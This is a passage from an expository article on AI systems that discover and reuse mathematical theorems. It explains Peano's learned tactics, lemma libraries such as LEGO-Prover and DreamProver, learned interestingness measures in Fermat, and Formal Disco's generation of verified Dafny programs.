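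C × [(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]²ᵗ

where C depends on the starting theorems and ε is the share of its training theorems that the prover may fail to master. The bound grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). In a tree where every theorem has three links, κ can be 3. If ε is 1%, the bound then grows by about 10% per iteration, or roughly 110-fold over 50 iterations.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The loop needs a way to list the neighbors of any theorem and an initial set of theorems with known proofs, whereas Minimo starts with only axioms. The branching condition is an assumption about mathematics itself, and it would be difficult to check for a language like Lean or Peano.

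Even where the assumptions hold, a large number of theorems may have little value. Chen and Li note that a prover could keep adding to its total by proving ever more complicated sums. They propose counting both the theorems a prover can already prove and those within a few links of them. If two provers can each prove six theorems, but the first prover's are all in one cluster and the second's are spread over two, the second has more new theorems within a few links.

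To make a conjecturer aim for this, they compare random walks that start from different conjectures. If two walks tend to end in the same places, the conjectures are probably variants of each other, and the conjecturer should not pursue both. The statements (x · 1) · 1 = x and ((x · 1) · 1) · 1 = x would presumably count as variants. However, the method favors variety, and a theorem can differ from all the others and still be useless for proving anything else.

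## Reusing what has been proved, as tactics and lemmas

Mathematicians usually build on theorems they have already proved rather than argue from the axioms. Someone who has proved 0 + n = n and succ(n) + m = succ(n + m) can prove a + b = b + a in a few lines. Minimo can't cite either theorem, even if it proved both in an earlier round, so it would have to repeat those two inductions inside the new proof. Its past proofs help only by training its network to choose steps better.

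Proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them. Suppose the first theorem in a series takes three steps to prove from the axioms, and each later proof takes one new step and two uses of the previous theorem, applied to different numbers. If a proved theorem can be cited as a lemma in one step, the first ten theorems take 30 steps in total. Otherwise, each use requires a full copy of the earlier proof, and the tenth theorem alone takes 2,047 steps.

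Poesia and Goodman's first agent had the opposite profile to Minimo. People supplied its problems, but it built reusable steps of its own.

### Tactics from algebra exercises

The experiment in *Peano* covers five sections of the algebra course on Khan Academy:

| Section | Example |
|---|---|
| Substituting and evaluating expressions | a = 10 · (5 − 2) |
| Combining like terms | a = (10 + x) − 5 |
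| One-step addition and subtraction equations | x + 5 = 8 |
| One-step multiplication and division equations | 3 · x = 12 |
| Two-step equations | x · 3 − 1 = 2 |

The site has only four to seven exercises per section, so Poesia and Goodman wrote 17 templates based on them and filled in random whole numbers. They gave the agent problems from all five sections in random order.

The Peano agent learns its policy with ConPoLe (Contrastive Policy Learning), an existing method for problems where the only feedback is whether a solution is complete. The agent attempts a batch of 500 problems, using its current policy to decide which partial solutions to continue. When it finds a solution, it trains its network to rank each state on the solution path above the other states it could have moved to. The improved policy should then solve some harder problems, and those solutions become the next training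 examples.

ConPoLe learned to solve every problem in the first two sections, where solutions take up to six steps. Solutions from the axioms take up to nine steps in the third section and keep getting longer after that. In all three equation sections, the agent solved only trivial cases such as x + 0 = 10. Two obstacles were the size of the search and how seldom the agent saw the same state twice. In the earlier environment for school exercises, an agent that simplifies x + 1 = 1 + 2 is left with just x + 1 = 3, which it may have solved before. In Peano, the state also contains the old equation and the fact that 1 + 2 = 3, so the network may not recognize a familiar problem.

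To solve x + 1 = 10, a teacher subtracts 1 from both sides and tells pupils to simplify, which they have practised in earlier lessons, so they don't need nine steps either. Poesia and Goodman let the agent create steps like "simplify" from its own solutions. After each batch, a program takes every run of two or more consecutive steps and compares runs of equal length in pairs. If two runs use the same axioms in the same order, the program combines them into a tactic by keeping what they have in common and putting parameters where they differ. This is called anti-unification.

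For example, one solution might use the zero axiom to get x + 0 = x and then rewrite answer = x + 0 as answer = x. Another might do the same with 7 + 0. The resulting tactic takes any sum of the form p + 0 and any statement containing it, and returns the simplified statement. It adds only this result to the state, so the intermediate equation doesn't create more options later.

Most pairs of runs yield tactics that are too rare to be worth having. The program therefore computes the utility of each tactic t:

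u = m(|t| − 1) / p

Here m is the number of places in the agent's solutions where the tactic fits, |t| is the number of steps it replaces, and p is the number of its parameters. Each use replaces |t| steps with one, so m(|t| − 1) is the total number of steps saved. For example, a hypothetical tactic that replaces two steps, fits in 60 places and has two parameters has a utility of 60 × 1 / 2 = 30. Another that replaces four steps, fits in 24 places and has three parameters has a utility of 24 × 3 / 3 = 24. The longer tactic would save more steps, 72 against 60, but it scores lower because it has more parameters to fill in. With a threshold of 25, only the shorter one would become an action.

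Before the next round of training, the agent rewrites its old solutions with the new tactics. Later tactics can then contain earlier ones.

With this addition, the agent learned to solve all five sections. Poesia and Goodman examine how it solved a one-step equation when it had 18 tactics. The solution has three steps: apply the same operation to both sides, simplify the left, and simplify the right. An agent choosing at random would find this solution with probability 1.28 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻¹² for a solution using only the axioms. Tactics give the agent more options at each step, so the whole gain comes from the shorter solution. If the solution without tactics takes nine steps, the agent chooses among about 22 options at each of them, compared with about 92 at each of the three steps with tactics.

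The exercises suit this method well because they come from 17 templates, which keep producing the same patterns. The tactics are fixed sequences of steps, so none of them can express "evaluate every operation you can", which needs a loop. A pattern also has to recur many times before the agent turns it into a tactic, whereas mathematicians can learn a technique from one striking proof. Poesia and Goodman give the example of Erdős, whose use of probability to prove a bound on Ramsey numbers grew into a standard method in combinatorics.

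### The order of the exercises

Tactics can call other tactics, so they also contain information about which problems build on which. Poesia and Goodman listed every tactic that each solution depends on, directly or indirectly, and placed one problem before another if the first problem's list was a proper subset of the second's. Many orders satisfy this rule, so they sampled 100 and counted the swaps of neighbouring problems needed to turn each into Khan Academy's order. The sampled orders were significantly closer to Khan Academy's than random ones were, but did not match it exactly. For instance, x + 0 = 2 can come very early because it needs only an axiom, while Khan Academy puts all such equations in the third section.

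They then trained a second agent on problems in one of these orders. It had to learn its own tactics, starting with the first third of the problems and getting another third each time its success rate reached 90%. It learned faster than the first agent, most clearly on the two-step equations. Poesia and Goodman compare this to students learning in a semester the calculus that took mathematicians centuries to develop. The comparison leaves out the time spent training the first agent, whose solutions determined the order, so only later learners save time.

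### Libraries of self-discovered theorems

A tactic stores a method of proof and has to run its steps again each time it is used, whereas a theorem needs to be proved only once. If a tactic can prove n² ≥ 0 for individual numbers, there is probably a general theorem covering all numbers. Poesia and Goodman hoped that later systems would learn such theorems as well as tactics.

Kasriel, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, built this aim into Minimo's loop with a framework called UseFor. It rates a theorem by whether later proofs reuse it and by whether it makes other proofs more likely. They trained a model from scratch in arithmetic, propositional logic and group theory. They report that it produced many theorems that were useful in later proofs and that a large language model also rated as useful. The language model's ratings are the weaker evidence,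 since a theorem can look useful without helping to prove anything.

Ota, Osa and Harada tested usefulness more directly in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* by giving their agent's theorems to other provers. The agent works in a Hilbert system, a form of propositional logic with only three axioms and one rule, modus ponens, which derives Y from X and X → Y. The only symbols besides variables are "implies" and "false", so "not A" is short for "A implies false". At each step, the agent either puts an axiom on a stack or applies modus ponens to the top two formulas. Proving even A → A takes five of these actions.

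Each attempt ends after seven actions, so the agent can find longer proofs only by turning theorems into new actions. After each generation of training, a program drops theorems that are special cases of others, such as (A → B) → (A → B), which is A → A with A → B in place of A. It then looks for theorems that the agent has found but seldom manages to prove again, and first adds those with the lowest estimated chance of success. If the agent has tried a theorem n times and succeeded m times, the estimate is (m + 1)/(n + 2). One failure in one attempt gives 1/3, while 18 failures in 18 attempts give 1/20.

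The library grew by 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 theorems over six generations, reaching 38. The agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including 30% of the 30 problems that Minimo's developers had collected from Kleene's textbook. GPT-5, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2025, solved about 23% of those problems at its highest reasoning setting without lemmas in the prompt. When Ota and colleagues added the 38 theorems to the prompt, the success rate rose for GPT-5 at every reasoning setting and for the older GPT-4o.

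One problem that GPT-5 solved only with the lemmas was A → (¬A → B). The library contains ¬A → (A → B), which differs only in the order of its two assumptions, but a Hilbert system has no rule for swapping them. GPT-5 also used a stranger lemma, (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C))). The two can be combined like this:

1. Modus ponens with the two lemmas gives D → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)), where D can be anything.
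2. One of the axioms distributes D over the implication, which gives (D → (¬A → A)) → (D → (¬A → B)).
3. Let D be A. The left side becomes A → (¬A → A), which is an instance of the axiom X → (Y → X), so modus ponens yields A → (¬A → B).

The stranger lemma is not among Kleene's problems, and few people would have thought to write it down.

The 30% is not comparable with Minimo's score on the same list, because the proof systems and the tests differ. Minimo can introduce assumptions, so A → A is immediate. The Hilbert system has no such step, and it expands "and" and "or" into nested implications. Minimo had a fixed search budget for each problem, whereas Ota and colleagues counted a problem as solved if its statement was among the theorems their agent had discovered. The result also doesn't show that their agent is a better prover than GPT-5, because GPT-5 had one attempt per problem while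 the agent took up to 1.4 million actions in each generation.

### The cost of a larger library

Peano's method of listing every legal step easily handles a library of thirty-eight theorems, but it would become impractical with a library that covered much of mathematics. The program tries every axiom and lemma against the objects in the state. If the state has 20 objects and a lemma takes two of them, there are up to 400 pairs to consider, or up to 400,000 with a thousand such lemmas. Types rule out most pairs early, but Minimo's network must still score every step that remains. A large library therefore requires premise selection, which means choosing a few relevant lemmas before the search starts.

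Proof assistant researchers have worked on this problem for years. People name and reuse only a tiny fraction of the intermediate results in formal proofs. In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) started from the unnamed results in two large libraries, one of which holds the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. They estimated how useful each result would be and made the best ones, up to millions of them, available to automated provers as lemmas. Combined with a learned relevance filter, these lemmas made the provers significantly stronger on new conjectures.

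It is less clear whether language models benefit from the lemmas they store. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined the logs of LEGO-Prover, which prompts a language model to write lemmas in Isabelle and retrieves them for later problems. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas the system had learned, only 1,233 appeared in the prompts that led to a successful proof, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions.

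A larger follow-up, *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026), ran LEGO-Prover with five other models and again found almost no reuse. The lemmas were too specialized. For example, one gives a formula for the product of 2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k) over all k below n, which another problem is unlikely to need.

The follow-up also compared costs. With OpenAI's o3-mini, LEGO-Prover proved 27.8% of a sample of competition problems for $218, while a simpler method without a library proved 19.4% for $16.50. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues cut LEGO-Prover's budget to about that of the simpler method, it proved 15.3%. With Llama 3.1, however, LEGO-Prover kept its lead at equal cost, by 15.7% to 8.2%, although there was hardly any reuse there either.

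These findings don't contradict the Khan Academy experiment, because Peano's agent adds a tactic only if it would have shortened many earlier solutions, whereas LEGO-Prover's lemmas mostly come from attempts at one particular problem. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) selects lemmas more like Peano does. (Xujie Si worked on this system and on both critiques.) It tries to prove a set of training theorems, groups similar intermediate results and asks a language model for a general lemma that would help with each group. When the library is full, it removes the least-used lemmas to keep the total under 100. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it solved 16 of 66 Putnam number theory problems, while the best earlier agent solved 3 with the same model. Zhang and colleagues also report that it used 48% fewer tokens to prove the test problems, not counting the tokens used to build the library.

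### Which ideas are worth pursuing?

An agent can count how often it has reused a lemma, but it has to decide which ideas to develop before it has that record. Lenat wrote rules for this decision by hand. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a measure of what is interesting. Their environment, Fermat, lets an agent create definitions as well as conjectures. For example, it can use multiplication to define "x divides y" as "there is a z such that x · z = y". They point out that Minimo can only work with the definitions it starts with.

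In Fermat, a short Python program scores each new concept, and the agent builds on those with high scores. A language model writes many such programs and repeatedly modifies the ones that lead the agent to the most items on a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems based on a number theory textbook. Starting from basic arithmetic, an agent that chose its actions at random found 4.4 of these items per run on average. An agent using the best hand-written measure, which prefers concepts that take few steps to construct, found 8.6. Agents using the evolved programs found between 22 and 24.

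Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested a version that saves useful pieces of the scoring programs for reuse. It improved faster at first, but in two of three settings it ended slightly below the version without saved pieces. They attribute this to "lock-in", where the saved pieces make new programs too similar to old ones. The final differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so this is only weak evidence that reuse can narrow a search.

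The learned measure also depends on the textbook. It rewards whatever leads to mathematics that people already value, and it may not give a high score to a valuable new idea. Even within the textbook, the agent found many more of the definitions than of the conjectures.

### From theorems to verified programs

Poesia's next project was to generate verified programs, which come with a specification and a proof that they meet it. Its goal was diversity rather than difficulty. This was one of his main projects as a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, where he worked from 2025 to August 2026 before leaving to become an assistant professor at the University of Michigan (Kempner Institute, 2026). *Formal Disco* (Poesia, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest public collection for Dafny, a language for such programs, has fewer than 800 files. The project's system wrote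 over 100,000 programs in Dafny and two other languages.

Formal Disco borrows a shared list of tasks from Lenat's AM but uses language models as the workers. One worker writes a small program, another repairs programs that fail the checker, and a third extends programs that pass, for instance by adding a lemma that builds on what is already there.

If the model trained on every program that passed, it could end up writing mostly simple programs. The system therefore computes how surprising each program is on features such as the structure of its loops or the size of its lemmas. If a share q of all programs has a certain loop structure, that structure's surprisal is −log q, which is about 0.1 for a structure found in 90% of programs and 4.6 for one found in 1%. The average surprisal over all programs is the feature's entropy, a standard measure of diversity. The model trains only on the third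 of its successful examples that rank highest for surprisal on at least one feature.

Claude models from Anthropic wrote the first programs, and the open model Qwen 2.5-Coder learned from these and then from its own. After five rounds, it matched or beat the Claude models at all three kinds of work, and its programs were more diverse on nearly every feature the training targeted. Human-written Dafny programs still had more varied logical annotations, the hints that help the checker find a proof, but the training did not target the form of these annotations. Training on the generated data also raised Qwen's success rate on a test of annotating programs for Verus, a verification tool for Rust, from 8.7% to 43% with one attempt per program.

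Unlike Minimo, which starts from nothing, Formal Disco needs pretrained models and ideas from outside. Each new program begins with a description of a software project picked at random from 100,000 on GitHub. When the language models had to come up with all the ideas themselves, the themes became much less varied.
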